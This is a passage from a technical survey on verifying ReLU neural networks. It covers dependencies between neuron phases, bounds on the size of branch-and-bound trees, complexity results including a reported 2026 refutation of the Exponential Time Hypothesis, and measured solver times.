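If two first-layer neurons both switch in the box and their boundaries do not meet there, exactly one of their four joint phases is missing. Botoeva, Kouvaros and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Verification of ReLU-Based Neural Networks via Dependency Analysis*, identify the missing phase by bounding each neuron's pre-activation over the inputs where the other's is zero. In the small network from the first section, z2 equals 1 wherever z1 is zero, and z1 equals -1 wherever z2 is zero. So z2 is already on when z1 switches on, and "z1 on, z2 off" never occurs. Each of the other three sign combinations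 rules out a different joint phase.

For one layer and two inputs, these missing joint phases determine R exactly if no three boundaries meet at a point, because each pair of boundaries that does not meet in the box reduces the number of cells by one. In Berzins's rabbit network, if the domain is a square, the first-layer boundaries that cross it form 666 pairs, and 345 of those pairs do not meet inside it. This lowers the number of first-layer patterns from a possible 704 to 359.

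Patterns can be missing even when every pair of neurons has all four joint phases. If three lines form a triangle inside the box, one of the eight patterns is missing. If twenty lines all cross one another inside the box, almost all patterns are missing, although no two of the neurons depend on each other. The number of dependent pairs can therefore greatly understate the dependence among the neurons.

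In deeper layers, two neurons may have all four joint phases even if their boundaries never meet. The second-layer neuron from section two is on below -0.5, off from -0.5 to 0.5, and on again above 0.5. A first-layer neuron that switches at 0 never switches at the same point as this one, but together they produce all four combinations.

### Parallel and duplicated neurons

As section two showed, m first-layer neurons with parallel boundaries have at most m + 1 patterns. With k such groups, each overall pattern combines one pattern from each group, so R is at most (m + 1)^k. Five groups of ten neurons have at most 11^5 = 161,051 patterns, compared with 2^50, or about 1.1 × 10^15, if all fifty neurons switched independently. If the ten neurons in each group are exact duplicates, they switch together, and at most 2^5 = 32 patterns remain.

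This cause matters most when there are many inputs. With five inputs, 50 boundaries in general position form at most 2,369,936 cells, and arranging them in five parallel groups lowers that maximum by a factor of about 15. With 50 or more inputs, general position allows all 2^50 patterns, and the same grouping lowers the maximum by a factor of about seven billion. An image network could therefore have a large gap for this reason, even though its input dimension doesn't usefully limit the number of patterns.

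Training is unlikely to make weights exactly parallel. When two boundaries are nearly parallel, the number of joint phases depends on whether they cross inside the region. For example, let z1 = x1 and z2 = x1 + 0.1·x2 + c on the square from -1 to 1. With c = 0.2, the boundaries cross at x2 = -2, outside the square, and only three of the four joint phases occur. With c = 0, they cross at the centre and all four occur, but the neurons have different phases on only 2.5% of the square. Random sampling can easily miss such thin regions, but an exact count includes them.

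Plate and colleagues use this kind of similarity to simplify networks. Their method merges two neurons in a layer if their outputs on sampled inputs are nearly proportional, up to a constant, and their phases rarely differ. It also shifts the biases of neurons that almost always have the same phase, so that they stop switching. In a demonstration with two inputs and random weights, the number of regions changed as follows:

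| Step | Regions afterwards |
|---|---|
| Original network | 107 |
| Remove neurons that are almost always off | 75 |
| Merge similar neurons | 65 |
| Fix neurons that are almost always on | 44 |

Merging removed 10 of the 63 regions that disappeared. In trained networks with two inputs and five layers of 25 neurons, the full procedure removed 16% to 18% of the regions on average, but this doesn't show how many were removed by merging. There is therefore little direct evidence of how common nearly parallel boundaries are after training. The method also changes the network's output slightly, so a proof about the simplified network may not hold for the original.

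### Phases that depend on earlier layers

A neuron that is off outputs zero, which can fix the phase of a neuron in the next layer. In an example from Botoeva and colleagues, two first-layer neurons, A and B, have pre-activations in [-1, 2] and [-2, 1], so their outputs lie in [0, 2] and [0, 1]. A second-layer neuron subtracts B's output from A's, so its pre-activation lies in [-1, 2]. If B is off, that range shrinks to [0, 2], and the verifier can treat the second-layer neuron as on without branching on it.

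The test for neurons in neighbouring layers generalizes this. It multiplies the earlier neuron's weight in the later neuron by the earlier neuron's upper bound, then subtracts the product from both of the later neuron's bounds. Switching the earlier neuron off forces the later one on if the new lower bound is at least zero, and off if the new upper bound is at most zero. In the example, the weight is -1 and the earlier neuron's upper bound is 1, so the later neuron's lower bound rises from -1 to 0.

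This test gives no information when the earlier neuron is on, because its output could still be anywhere between 0 and its upper bound. But an on phase can still determine the phase of a neuron in a later layer. Suppose x lies between -1 and 1, two first-layer neurons compute max(0, x) and max(0, x + 0.5), and a second-layer neuron has pre-activation max(0, x + 0.5) - 0.4. If the first neuron is on, x is positive, so the second-layer neuron must also be on, even though the first neuron isn't connected to it.

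Davis and Wu (2026), in *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification*, find such links by trying out each phase:

1. Fix one unstable neuron in one phase and recompute the bounds with a quick method.
2. If the bounds contradict each other, that phase is impossible and the neuron always has the other one.
3. Otherwise, record every other unstable neuron whose new bounds allow only one phase. The fixed phase implies that phase.
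4. Repeat for the other phase and for all remaining unstable neurons.

Whenever "A on" forces "B on", "B off" also forces "A off". In the example above, fixing the first neuron as on restricts x to between 0 and 1, which puts the second-layer pre-activation between 0.1 and 1.1.

The procedure covers all the causes described so far. If one phase of a neuron is impossible, the neuron only looked unstable, and an implication between two neurons means that a joint phase is missing, whatever the cause. The procedure takes two rounds of bounding per unstable neuron and can miss links when the quick bounds are loose. It also cannot find the missing pattern of three lines that form a triangle, because fixing one neuron leaves both phases open for each of the others. Finding such a pattern would require fixing several neurons at once.

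Tighter bounds on individual neurons cannot replace these implications. In the example with four corners, every bound is already exact, but n is still 4. A verifier that uses the implication "if z1 is on, the other three are off" can skip three splits after fixing z1 as on.

### What the measurements show

A dependency between two neurons excludes one of their four joint phases, which rules out a quarter of all 2^n patterns. Different dependencies can rule out some of the same patterns, so the number of dependencies alone does not determine how many patterns remain. If 50 neurons form 25 separate pairs with one dependency each, 3^25 patterns remain, or about 8.5 × 10^11. If the 50 neurons instead form a chain in which each neuron that is on forces the next one on, the 49 dependencies leave only 51 patterns.

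Botoeva and colleagues measured how much time dependencies save, not how many there are. Their verifier looks for dependencies during branch-and-bound and adds them to the mixed-integer program as constraints. They argue that dependencies are rarer at the root, where most neurons are still unstable and a single neuron has less influence on the others. The test network was trained on MNIST and had two layers of 512 neurons, and each pixel could change by up to 0.05. The table shows the average time per image over the images that every version solved.

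| Dependencies used | Seconds |
|---|---|
| None | 38.15 |
| Within a layer | 33.03 |
| Between layers | 30.06 |
| Both | 25.81 |

Using both kinds saved about a third of the time, so unstable neurons in these image regions depend on one another enough to be useful. That saving already accounts for the time spent searching for dependencies. The verifier worked best when it ran the analysis at only about one in every 4,000 to 7,000 opportunities, so we can't tell from the times how many dependencies a full search would have found. For the ACAS Xu networks, Botoeva and colleagues switched the analysis off and relied on splitting the input box.

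*Towards Scalable Complete Verification of Relu Neural Networks via Dependency-based Branching* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2021) uses the same tests to decide where to branch. Its verifier builds a graph with two points for each unstable neuron, one for each phase, and an arrow from each phase to every phase it forces. Following the arrows from either phase of a neuron shows which neurons that choice would fix. The verifier counts these for both phases and splits the neuron with the largest combined count. If the arrows from one phase lead to both phases of some neuron, no input can produce the starting phase, and the verifier discards that half of the split.

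Kouvaros and Lomuscio compared the dependency rule with choosing neurons at random. They used 25 MNIST images and a network with six layers of 256 neurons, allowing pixel changes of up to 0.05 and a limit of 30 minutes. The dependency rule solved all 25 problems in an average of 606 seconds, while random choice solved 18 and averaged 1,105 seconds. This is further evidence that some neurons in image networks determine the phases of many others, although Kouvaros and Lomuscio do not report how many phases a typical split fixed.

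*Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* scores a split partly by how evenly it divides the fixed neurons between its two halves. In Marabou, the score is ab/(a + b + 1), where a and b are the numbers of other neurons fixed by each phase of the split neuron. Fixing nine neurons in one half and one in the other scores about 0.8, while fixing five in each scores about 2.3. Using implications from their phase-by-phase procedure, Davis and Wu proved up to 34% more properties than Marabou and α,β-CROWN did without them.

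For ACAS Xu, the best indication is still Katz and colleagues' observation that splitting on about a tenth of the neurons often fixed the phases of all the rest. That figure combines all the causes, because splitting also tightens bounds that were loose at the start. None of these studies separates neurons that only looked unstable from those whose phases depended on others, so they do not show how much of the gap between R and 2^n each cause explains.

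### Removing redundant neurons, and regions that barely differ

If the network itself may change, unstable neurons can be removed without finding out why they are unstable. *Linearity Grafting* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) ranks neurons by how many images they are unstable for and by how little they matter to the network's output. It replaces the ReLU in the selected neurons with a linear function and then trains its slope and intercept, so these neurons never need a split. This made complete verification possible for networks with 17 million parameters. Unlike tighter bounds, grafting can lower R as well as n, because it also removes neurons that really switch. As with merging, the proof applies to the modified network.

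Neurons can also be redundant without changing R. The network may compute nearly the same affine function on two neighbouring regions, even though their patterns differ. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) reports significant redundancy of this kind after clustering the regions of small networks and of larger ones trained on handwritten digits.

In *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?*, Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues (2022) measured how much the regions contribute to a network's nonlinearity. They followed 1,024 closed paths through training images and slightly shifted copies of them, counting the regions along each path and measuring how far the network's output departed from a straight line between successive images. If all regions contributed equally, paths with more regions should have shown larger departures. In networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100,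 the rank correlation between the two measures was weak, ranging from -0.15 to 0.27.

They then trained wider and wider versions of one network on CIFAR-10, with 20% of the labels wrong. The number of regions kept rising with width, but the output's departure from a straight line peaked at about the width where the network first fitted all the training labels, and then fell. Past that width, neighbouring regions became more alike. The output may depart from a straight line differently in other directions. Still, if many neighbouring regions compute almost the same function, a relaxation may be able to prove the property for all of them without separating their patterns.

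## How is the size of a branch-and-bound tree related to the number of realized patterns?

The number of realized patterns, R, limits how large a branch-and-bound tree can become, provided the verifier recognizes combinations of phases that no input can produce. R sets no minimum size, and even a region with billions of patterns may need only one node, because a relaxation can prove the property for all of them together.

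### An upper limit on the number of nodes

Each node of the tree fixes the phases of some neurons, and we can assign to it every realized pattern that agrees with those phases. The root has all R patterns, and each split divides a node's patterns between its two children. A node is infeasible exactly when it has no patterns.

Every node has either two children or none, so a tree with s splits has 2s + 1 nodes, of which s + 1 are leaves. Suppose the verifier closes every infeasible node as soon as it appears. It can also close any node in which all phases are fixed, with a single linear program. The number of splits is then limited:

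1. The verifier splits only feasible nodes, and each of these has at least one realized pattern.
2. Two nodes at the same depth have no pattern in common, so each depth has at most R feasible nodes.
3. No path fixes the same neuron twice, so splits occur only at depths 0 to n - 1.
4. There are therefore at most nR splits, and the tree has at most 2nR + 1 nodes.

For some networks, the tree nearly reaches this limit. Ten copies of one neuron have two realized patterns, all on and all off. After the first split, a verifier that doesn't detect the duplication splits the other nine copies in both halves, and each split produces one infeasible node. If nothing except infeasibility closes a node early, the tree has 39 nodes, and the limit is 41.

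The limit is lower if the verifier also fixes implied phases without branching on them. Every split then has two feasible children, so every leaf has at least one realized pattern. No two leaves share a pattern, so the tree has at most R leaves and 2R - 1 nodes. The tree for the ten copies then needs only three nodes.

Without either assumption, the only general limit is the size of the complete tree, 2^(n+1) - 1 nodes. The table compares the three limits. In the rabbit network, n is at most 87 if the domain is a square, and the last row uses the largest R that a single layer can have.

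| Network | n | R | 2R - 1 | 2nR + 1 | 2^(n+1) - 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The small network | 3 | 6 | 11 | 37 | 15 |
| Ten copies of a neuron | 10 | 2 | 3 | 41 | 2,047 |
| Berzins's rabbit network | 87 | 1,185 | 2,369 | 206,191 | 3.1 × 10^26 |
| One layer, five inputs | 300 | 2.0 × 10^10 | 4.0 × 10^10 | 1.2 × 10^13 | 4.1 × 10^90 |

For very small networks, 2nR + 1 can exceed the size of the complete tree, as in the first row. In the other rows, it is far smaller. These limits on the number of nodes hold for every property and every order of splitting, but the time per node varies a lot between verifiers.

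R limits the number of leaves, not the depth of the tree. Plate and colleagues write that the number of linear regions corresponds to the maximum depth of a branch-and-bound tree. But under their definition of a region, that number counts the feasible settings of the binary variables, and each setting is a possible leaf. The depth is at most n. In the small network, R is 6, but no path is longer than three splits. With ten copies of a neuron, R is 2, and a path can still have ten splits.

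A feasibility test that uses linear programs can also accept more patterns than there are cells, because linear programs can express z ≥ 0 but not z > 0. Both halves of a split therefore include the inputs where z is exactly zero. If 20 lines in the plane pass through one point, they form only 40 cells, but that point satisfies all 2^20 combinations of z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0, so a linear program would accept every combination as feasible. For almost all weights and biases, no such coincidence occurs. In a network without biases, though, every first-layer boundary passes through the origin, so any box that contains the origin is affected.

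### Why R is not a lower limit

Let the output of the small network be

f = ReLU(z2) - ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z3),

with z1 = x1 - 0.5, z2 = x1 + 0.5 and z3 = x2, on the box where both inputs lie between -1 and 1. Since z2 is always larger than z1, f is never negative, and its minimum is 0.

The triangle relaxation gives a slightly lower value. It allows the first neuron's output to be as high as 0.25(x1 + 1), while the other two outputs can be as low as their true values. The lowest relaxed value of f is therefore the minimum of max(0, x1 + 0.5) - 0.25(x1 + 1), which is -0.125 at x1 = -0.5.

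The size of the tree now depends on what the verifier has to prove:

- If the property is that f is at least -0.2, the root's bound of -0.125 already proves it, and the tree has one node.
- If the property is that f is at least -0.1, the bound is too low and the verifier has to split. With z1 off, the first neuron outputs exactly zero, and the bound rises to 0. With z1 on, x1 is at least 0.5, and the bound is 1. Both halves close, so the tree has three nodes.
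- If the property is that f is at least 0.1, it is false. The input (-1, -1) gives 0, so a verifier that tries this input stops at the root.

The box contains six realized patterns in all three cases. For a larger example, let the output be ReLU(x1) + … + ReLU(xd), with every input between -1 and 1. All 2^d patterns occur, but the relaxation requires every neuron's output to be nonnegative, so the lower bound at the root is 0. One node is therefore enough to prove that the output is never negative, for any d.

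The order of splitting also matters. Suppose the verifier has to prove that f is at least -0.1, uses linear programs with the pre-activation bounds from the root, and splits z3 first. The bound stays at -0.125 in both halves, because the relaxation of z3 did not cause the gap. Splitting z2 next does not help either. Only the third split, on z1, closes the nodes, which gives the complete tree of 15 nodes instead of three. Two of its leaves are infeasible because they combine z1 on with z2 off. If the verifier looked up in a list of implications that z2 off forces z1 off, it would skip the two z1 splits where z2 is off, and the tree would have 11 nodes, which equals 2R - 1.

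One plausible rule, branching on the neuron with the largest relaxation error, would make this mistake. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) defines a neuron's relaxation error as the area between the linear bounds and the exact ReLU. With the triangle relaxation, this area is half the product of the neuron's upper bound and the absolute value of its lower bound, which gives 0.375 for z1 and z2 and 0.5 for z3. The third neuron has the largest error, but the relaxation can only overestimate its output. Since f has a positive weight on that neuron, an overestimate never lowers the minimum.

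Swisa and Katz give a similar example with a toy network. One choice for the first split contradicts the violated output in one half, so that half closes immediately. Another choice only adds x1 ≤ x2 to one half and x1 ≥ x2 to the other, and neither half closes.

### How infeasible nodes enlarge the tree

An infeasible node is harmless if the verifier closes it immediately, but it still adds to the count. For example, leave out the third neuron and let the output be

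g = ReLU(z1) - ReLU(z2).

The two neurons have three realized patterns, so 2R - 1 is 5. The true minimum of g is -1, reached at every x1 from 0.5 upwards, and the verifier has to prove that g is at least -1.1. At the root, the triangle relaxation gives a bound of -1.125, which is too low. With linear programs, splitting z2 first would close both halves immediately. If the verifier splits z1 first instead, the result depends on how it uses the split.

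| Treatment of the split | Bound with z1 on | Bound with z1 off | Nodes in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound propagation ignores it | -1.5 | -1.5 | 7 |
| Linear program, pre-activation bounds from the root | -1.125 | -1.125 | 7 |
| Pre-activation bounds recomputed after the split | -1 | -1 | 3 |

In the first row, the verifier replaces the first neuron's output by z1 but still lets x1 range from -1 to 1. Its interval for z2 remains -0.5 to 1.5, so z2 counts as unstable and the verifier splits it. One of the new nodes has z1 on and z2 off, a pattern no input can produce. On that node g equals x1 - 0.5, and its lowest value over the whole box is -1.5, which is still too low even though no neuron is left to split.

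Bound propagation alone can therefore fail to prove a true property. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) points out that a verifier using only bound propagation is not guaranteed to reach an answer even if it tries every combination of phases. The paper's method uses fast bound propagation for most of the search and a linear program where a feasibility check is unavoidable. In the example, a linear program for the unresolved node finds the contradiction between x1 ≥ 0.5 and x1 ≤ -0.5. The feasible node with z1 off and z2 on also needs a linear program, because its bound over the whole box is also -1.5, although its true minimum is -1.

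In the second row, the linear program enforces x1 ≥ 0.5 when z1 is on, but its upper line for the second neuron still joins the ends of the interval from -0.5 to 1.5. At x1 = 0.5, this line allows an output of 1.125 instead of 1, so the relaxation still allows g to be as low as -1.125. The verifier splits z2, closes the infeasible half immediately, and again ends up with seven nodes. This is more than 2R - 1 because the verifier did not skip the implied phase, but it is within the limit of 2nR + 1 = 13.

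In the third row, the verifier applies x1 ≥ 0.5 to the input box and recomputes the interval for z2, which becomes [1, 1.5]. The second neuron is now stable, and g is exactly -1. With z1 off, the interval for z2 shrinks to [-0.5, 1], which also raises the bound to -1, and the verifier never opens an infeasible node.

The second row resembles common practice. According to Zhou and colleagues, existing implementations keep the pre-activation bounds computed at the start, because updating them at every node would take too long. A larger tree can be better if each node takes much less time to process.

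The β-CROWN multipliers, introduced in *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), improve the bounds in the first row. With z1 on, ordinary bound propagation gives the lower bound 0.25·x1 - 1.25. Since z1 is at least zero on this node, subtracting 0.25·z1 leaves a valid lower bound. The x1 terms cancel, and the result is -1.125, the same as from the linear program. On the infeasible node, g equals x1 - 0.5, and we can subtract (1 + t)·z1 and add t·z2 for any t ≥ 0. The result is t, so we can make the bound as high as we like, which is possible only because the node contains no inputs.

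(Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with the pre-activation x + y and the split x - y ≥ 0, for inputs between -1 and 1. That split does not narrow the range of x + y, since the corners (1, 1) and (-1, -1) both satisfy it. With x - y ≥ 1, the range would shrink from between -2 and 2 to between -1 and 1.)

Adding the two contradictory inequalities, x1 - 0.5 ≥ 0 and -x1 - 0.5 ≥ 0, also proves that the node is empty, because the sum is -1 ≥ 0. Farkas' lemma guarantees such a combination whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution. *PICID* (2025) describes proofs of whole properties that follow the search tree and store one such combination for every leaf. The constraints in these proofs include the violation of the property, so feasible leaves that satisfy the property also have such a combination. The number of leaves therefore measures both the length of the proof and the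 work of the search.

### Infeasible nodes that a linear program misses

With one hidden layer, each fixed phase is a linear inequality in the inputs. The verifier therefore detects every infeasible node with a linear program, however few neurons it has fixed, and the tree has at most 2nR + 1 nodes.

In a deeper network, a neuron's pre-activation is not affine while earlier neurons are still open, so the linear program has to use the relaxation of those neurons. The second-layer neuron from the first section has the pre-activation

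w = ReLU(z2) - ReLU(z1) + 0.1,

which is never below 0.1. The relaxation allows w to be as low as -0.025, so a linear program accepts the node "w off" although no input produces it. If the verifier then splits z1, it finds both halves infeasible, since w is at least 1.1 in one and 0.1 in the other. The infeasible node has cost two further nodes.

A branch-and-bound tree can have exponentially more nodes than there are realized patterns. Take a single input x between -1 and 1 and m + 1 pairs of first-layer neurons, all computing ReLU(x). For each of the first m pairs, a second-layer neuron computes the difference between the two outputs plus 0.1. This is always 0.1, and the network has only two realized patterns. But at x = 0 the relaxation allows each first-layer output to be anywhere from 0 to 0.5, independently of the others. The second-layer pre-activations can then take any values between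 -0.4 and 0.6, so the linear program accepts all 2^m combinations of their phases.

Now let the network's output be the difference between the two outputs of the last pair, passed on through stable neurons. The output is always zero, but the relaxation gives a lower bound of -0.5. A verifier can prove that the output is at least -0.1 with three nodes if it splits the subtracted neuron in the last pair. If it starts with the m second-layer neurons instead, it opens 2^m nodes without making any progress, which for m = 30 is more than a billion nodes in a region with two patterns.

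A verifier can rule this out by finishing each layer before it splits any neuron in the next. Each split then adds a linear constraint on the inputs, so the feasibility test is exact and the tree has at most 2nR + 1 nodes. If the verifier also computes each neuron's exact range on the current node, it can skip neurons whose phase is already implied, which lowers the limit to 2R - 1. This is the cutting algorithm from the section on counting, except that it stops wherever the relaxation already proves the property. However, the verifier may have to fix many first-layer neurons that hardly affect the property before it can split an important neuron in a later layer.

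### Worst cases that no splitting order avoids

For some problems, every tree is large, and the clearest results come from integer programming. In the big-M encoding, fixing a neuron's phase means setting one binary variable to 0 or 1, which Dey, Dubey and Molinaro (2021) call simple branching in *Lower Bounds on the Size of General Branch-and-Bound Trees*. General branching may also split on combinations of variables, for instance into δ1 + δ2 ≤ 1 and δ1 + δ2 ≥ 2. Jeroslow and Chvátal had already found integer programs that require exponentially large trees with simple branching but can be solved with small trees using general branching.

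Dey and colleagues proved that any general tree needs at least 2^n leaves for the n-dimensional cross-polytope. This shape is the unit cube with its corners cut off, and the solver has to prove that it contains no point whose coordinates are all 0 or 1. If a leaf's branching constraints allow two corners of the cube, they also allow the midpoint between them. At least one coordinate of that midpoint is 0.5, so the midpoint is far enough from every corner to lie in the cross-polytope. The leaf's linear program then has a solution, and the solver cannot close the leaf. Each closed leaf can therefore cover at most one of the 2^n corners.

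The result does not depend on exact coefficients, since an exponential lower bound on tree size still holds, with high probability, when random noise is added to them. Dey and colleagues also proved that some travelling-salesman problems need trees whose size grows exponentially with the number of cities. However, they cite their earlier result that simple branching usually needs only a polynomial number of nodes for certain classes of random integer programs.

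These theorems are not about neural networks, and no comparable theorem for ReLU splitting appears to have been published. But a similar argument works for a simple network. The network has k inputs between -1 and 1 and, for each input xi, two neurons that both compute ReLU(xi). It subtracts the second neuron's value from the first's in each pair and adds up the differences, so its output is always zero. The property to verify is that the output is at least -0.1.

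1. For each pair, the triangle relaxation allows a difference of -0.5, at xi = 0. The root's bound is -0.5·k.
2. A split can remove this error only for the pair to which the neuron belongs. The verifier therefore cannot close a feasible node until it has fixed a neuron in every pair.
3. Consider the 2^k inputs in which each coordinate is 0.5 or -0.5. A node that fixes a neuron in every pair fixes the sign of every coordinate, so it contains at most one of these inputs.
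4. Every one of these inputs has to lie in some leaf, so there are at least 2^k leaves.

Here R is 2^k, so the smallest tree has exactly 2R - 1 nodes. The sum ReLU(x1) + ... + ReLU(xd) also has exponentially many patterns, but it needs only one node. We therefore can't tell the easiest property from the hardest by the number of patterns alone.

A verifier that merged identical neurons would solve this example immediately. Adding 0.01 to one pre-activation in each pair makes the neurons different, so merging no longer helps. Each pair still has a relaxation error of nearly 0.5, and each difference is at most 0.01. For up to 40 pairs, the differences combined cannot offset the error from even one unsplit pair, so the tree still needs 2^k leaves. These limits apply to verifiers that split phases and use the triangle relaxation. A tighter relaxation, or constraints that link the neurons in a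 pair, could give a much smaller tree.

### What NP-hardness adds

A lower limit for one kind of tree does not rule out a fast method of another kind. The NP-completeness result of Katz and colleagues is relevant here because it concerns the verification problem itself, not a particular method. Such a result can be proved by encoding logic formulas as networks with a single hidden layer. Each logical variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, where 1 means true. For a clause such as "p or q or not r", let s = p + q + (1 - r). At inputs of 0 and 1, ReLU(1 - s) is 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false. Adding the term x - ReLU(2x - 1) for each input x penalizes values in between, because this term equals the smaller of x and 1 - x.

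The sum of these terms is never negative, and it is zero exactly when every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. The output is therefore positive throughout the box if and only if the formula has no solution. A fast verifier for all such networks could quickly decide whether any logic formula has a solution, which would imply P = NP.

If P ≠ NP, no relaxation and splitting rule that run in polynomial time per node can keep the tree polynomial in size for every network. The networks in this encoding have one input per variable in the formula, and the neurons that compute ReLU(2x - 1) can switch independently, so R is at least 2 to the number of variables. The result therefore doesn't cover networks with few inputs.

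Listing all regions takes polynomial time if the numbers of inputs and layers are fixed. Fixing only the number of inputs is probably not enough. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* proves that deciding whether a network of arbitrary depth ever has a positive output is NP-hard, even with a single input. This fits the earlier result that the number of patterns in a one-input network can grow exponentially with depth.

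For a fixed number of inputs d, the running time is polynomial in the network's size, but d appears in the exponent, so the method is practical only for small d. A better method would take time proportional to some function of d multiplied by a fixed power of the network's size. The paper shows that such a method is unlikely to exist, even for networks with one hidden layer. The proof turns a graph whose vertices have k colours into a network with k inputs. The network's maximum is k + k(k - 1)/2 if the graph contains k vertices, one of each colour, that are all connected to one another, and at least 1 lower otherwise. Finding such a group of vertices is W[1]-hard, so a method of the better kind for networks would also give one for a large class of other problems that researchers believe have none.

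### The refuted hypothesis

The September 2026 version of the same paper concludes that listing all regions is essentially optimal. It derives a minimum running time of roughly N^d, up to a constant factor in the exponent, from the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis is that, for some constant c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cv) on formulas with v variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a logic formula with at most three variables per clause has a solution.

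The hypothesis is false. In October 2026, OpenAI published a faster algorithm than it allows, with a computer-checked proof. Lance Fortnow's post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the algorithm's running time as a polynomial multiplied by 2 to the power of a constant times v·log log v/√(log v). Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another refutation, found by an internal Claude model. Its algorithm is deterministic and also counts the solutions.

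Without the hypothesis, we no longer have grounds to claim that listing regions is essentially optimal. The claim may still be true, since, as Fortnow notes, a false hypothesis can have true consequences. The NP-hardness and W[1]-hardness results still hold because they are reductions from one problem to another and don't use the hypothesis. However, the hypothesis also implied that W[1]-hard problems have no fixed-parameter tractable algorithms, which must now be assumed separately.

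The new algorithms do not make verification faster in practice. For a formula with v = 1,000,000 variables, log log v/√(log v) is about 0.97 with base-2 logarithms, so any saving over ordinary exponential time appears only for enormous formulas. The algorithms also do not extend to NP problems in general. Fortnow gives Subset Sum and the travelling-salesman problem as examples where translation into 3-SAT creates too many variables. The same problem arises for a ReLU network, because the formula would need many variables to represent each neuron's arithmetic, so a running time below 2^v for the formula does not give one below 2^n for a network with n unstable neurons.

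The limits on tree size do not change, since they apply to particular search methods and do not depend on any assumption about 3-SAT. With the triangle relaxation, branch-and-bound still needs 2^k leaves for the network of paired neurons.

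## Do solver times and tree sizes follow the number of realized patterns?

In theory, a given number of realized patterns, R, allows both tiny and very large trees. In published measurements that compare similar networks on the same verification question, solvers usually take longer on networks with more realized patterns. But solving time can also change by a factor of nearly 3,000 when only the property changes, which leaves the network, the region and R the same.

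### Region counts and solving times for 1,080 networks

Plate, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks*, trained 1,080 networks with one to ten hidden layers of 25 or 50 neurons to approximate three standard test functions of two inputs. They counted the regions in each network's input domain by crossing from one region to the next. Each region corresponds to one activation pattern, so their count is R. They then used Gurobi, a commercial solver for mixed-integer programs, to find each network's lowest output, with the big-M encoding and a limit of 300 seconds per problem.

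Minimizing an output is a demanding form of verification because the solver has to prove that no input gives a value below the best one found, a property that holds with almost no slack. A robustness property may hold by a wide margin, and then many sub-problems close early. The domain here is also the whole area the training data came from, rather than a small box around one input. The measurements are therefore better evidence of how R, the bounds and the time relate than of how long a typical robustness query takes.

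Each row of the table compares networks or encodings that differ only in the listed change. The weight penalty (ℓ1 regularization) adds the sum of the weights' absolute values, multiplied by the number shown, to the training objective. Dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons during training, which forces the network to store information redundantly. All columns except the one for stable neurons give ratios to the unchanged version, so 1 means no effect.

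| Change | Regions | Width of the pre-activation intervals | Share of stable neurons | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight penalty 10^-3 | 0.283 | 0.009 | +38 points | 0.028 |
| Weight penalty 10^-4 | 0.463 | 0.024 | +22 points | 0.059 |
| Weight penalty 10^-5 | 0.817 | 0.052 | +12 points | 0.109 |
| Weight penalty 10^-6 | 1.089 | 0.133 | +15 points | 0.208 |
| Weight penalty 10^-7 | 0.996 | 0.261 | +21 points | 0.280 |
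| 10% dropout | 4.098 | 12.761 | -20 points | 5.825 |
| 20% dropout | 3.513 | 15.403 | -21 points | 4.845 |
| Bounds tightened by linear programs | 1 | 0.541 | +5.5 points | 0.570 |
| Weights rescaled | 1 | 0.388 | 0 | 0.936 |

Tightening the bounds gives the clearest comparison because it leaves the network, and therefore every region, unchanged. With the tighter bounds, Gurobi needed only 57% as much time as before.

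Rescaling the weights also leaves R unchanged. It multiplies a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number c and divides its outgoing weights by c, so the network still computes the same function. Plate and colleagues chose the factors to make the weights as small as possible overall. The intervals shrank to 39% of their original width, but solver time fell by only 6%. This is expected, because the neuron's pre-activation, its two bounds and its output all change by the same factor, so the relaxation is the same apart from its units. Narrower intervals therefore help only if they make the relaxation tighter.

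The weakest penalty, 10^-7, barely changed the number of regions but cut solver time to 28% of that for unpenalized networks. More neurons were stable, so Gurobi had fewer binary variables to branch on. With a penalty of 10^-6, the networks had 9% more regions than unpenalized ones but took about a fifth of the time.

For the strongest penalty and for dropout, the number of regions and the time moved in the same direction. A penalty of 10^-3 cut the number of regions to 28% and the time to 2.8%, while 10% dropout multiplied the number of regions by 4.1 and the time by 5.8. But the bounds and the share of stable neurons also changed a lot in these networks, so the ratios don't show how much of the change in time comes from R. Large penalties also made the networks less accurate, so Gurobi was minimizing a somewhat different function.

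The time ratios cover only the problems that Gurobi solved both with and without the change. Gurobi solved 151 of the 360 problems within the limit without a penalty, and 349 with the strongest penalty. The time ratios therefore leave out most of the problems that were hardest without a penalty, and probably understate how much the penalties help. The region ratios have no such restriction, so the two columns describe different sets of networks.

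### Eight versions of a 125-neuron network

The 2026 study of region reduction by Plate and colleagues gives absolute numbers for one network size. They trained ten networks with two inputs and five layers of 25 neurons to approximate one of the same test functions, five without a weight penalty and five with a penalty of 10^-5. They then simplified each network in three ways. Region reduction merges similar neurons and stops others from switching. Pruning removes the 20% of neurons with the smallest weights in each layer and briefly retrains the rest. The third method trains a new network of that smaller size, called a student, to imitate the original. The table shows averages over five networks.

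| Network | Regions | Seconds | Seconds with tighter bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, original | 6,717 | 146.5 | 49.3 |
| No penalty, region-reduced | 5,670 | 49.3 | 20.3 |
| No penalty, pruned | 5,154 | 31.7 | 10.0 |
| No penalty, student | 4,321 | 20.6 | 5.9 |
| Penalty, original | 8,560 | 10.2 | 3.3 |
| Penalty, region-reduced | 7,045 | 10.4 | 1.6 |
| Penalty, pruned | 4,232 | 24.9 | 8.2 |
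| Penalty, student | 5,422 | 20.0 | 4.1 |

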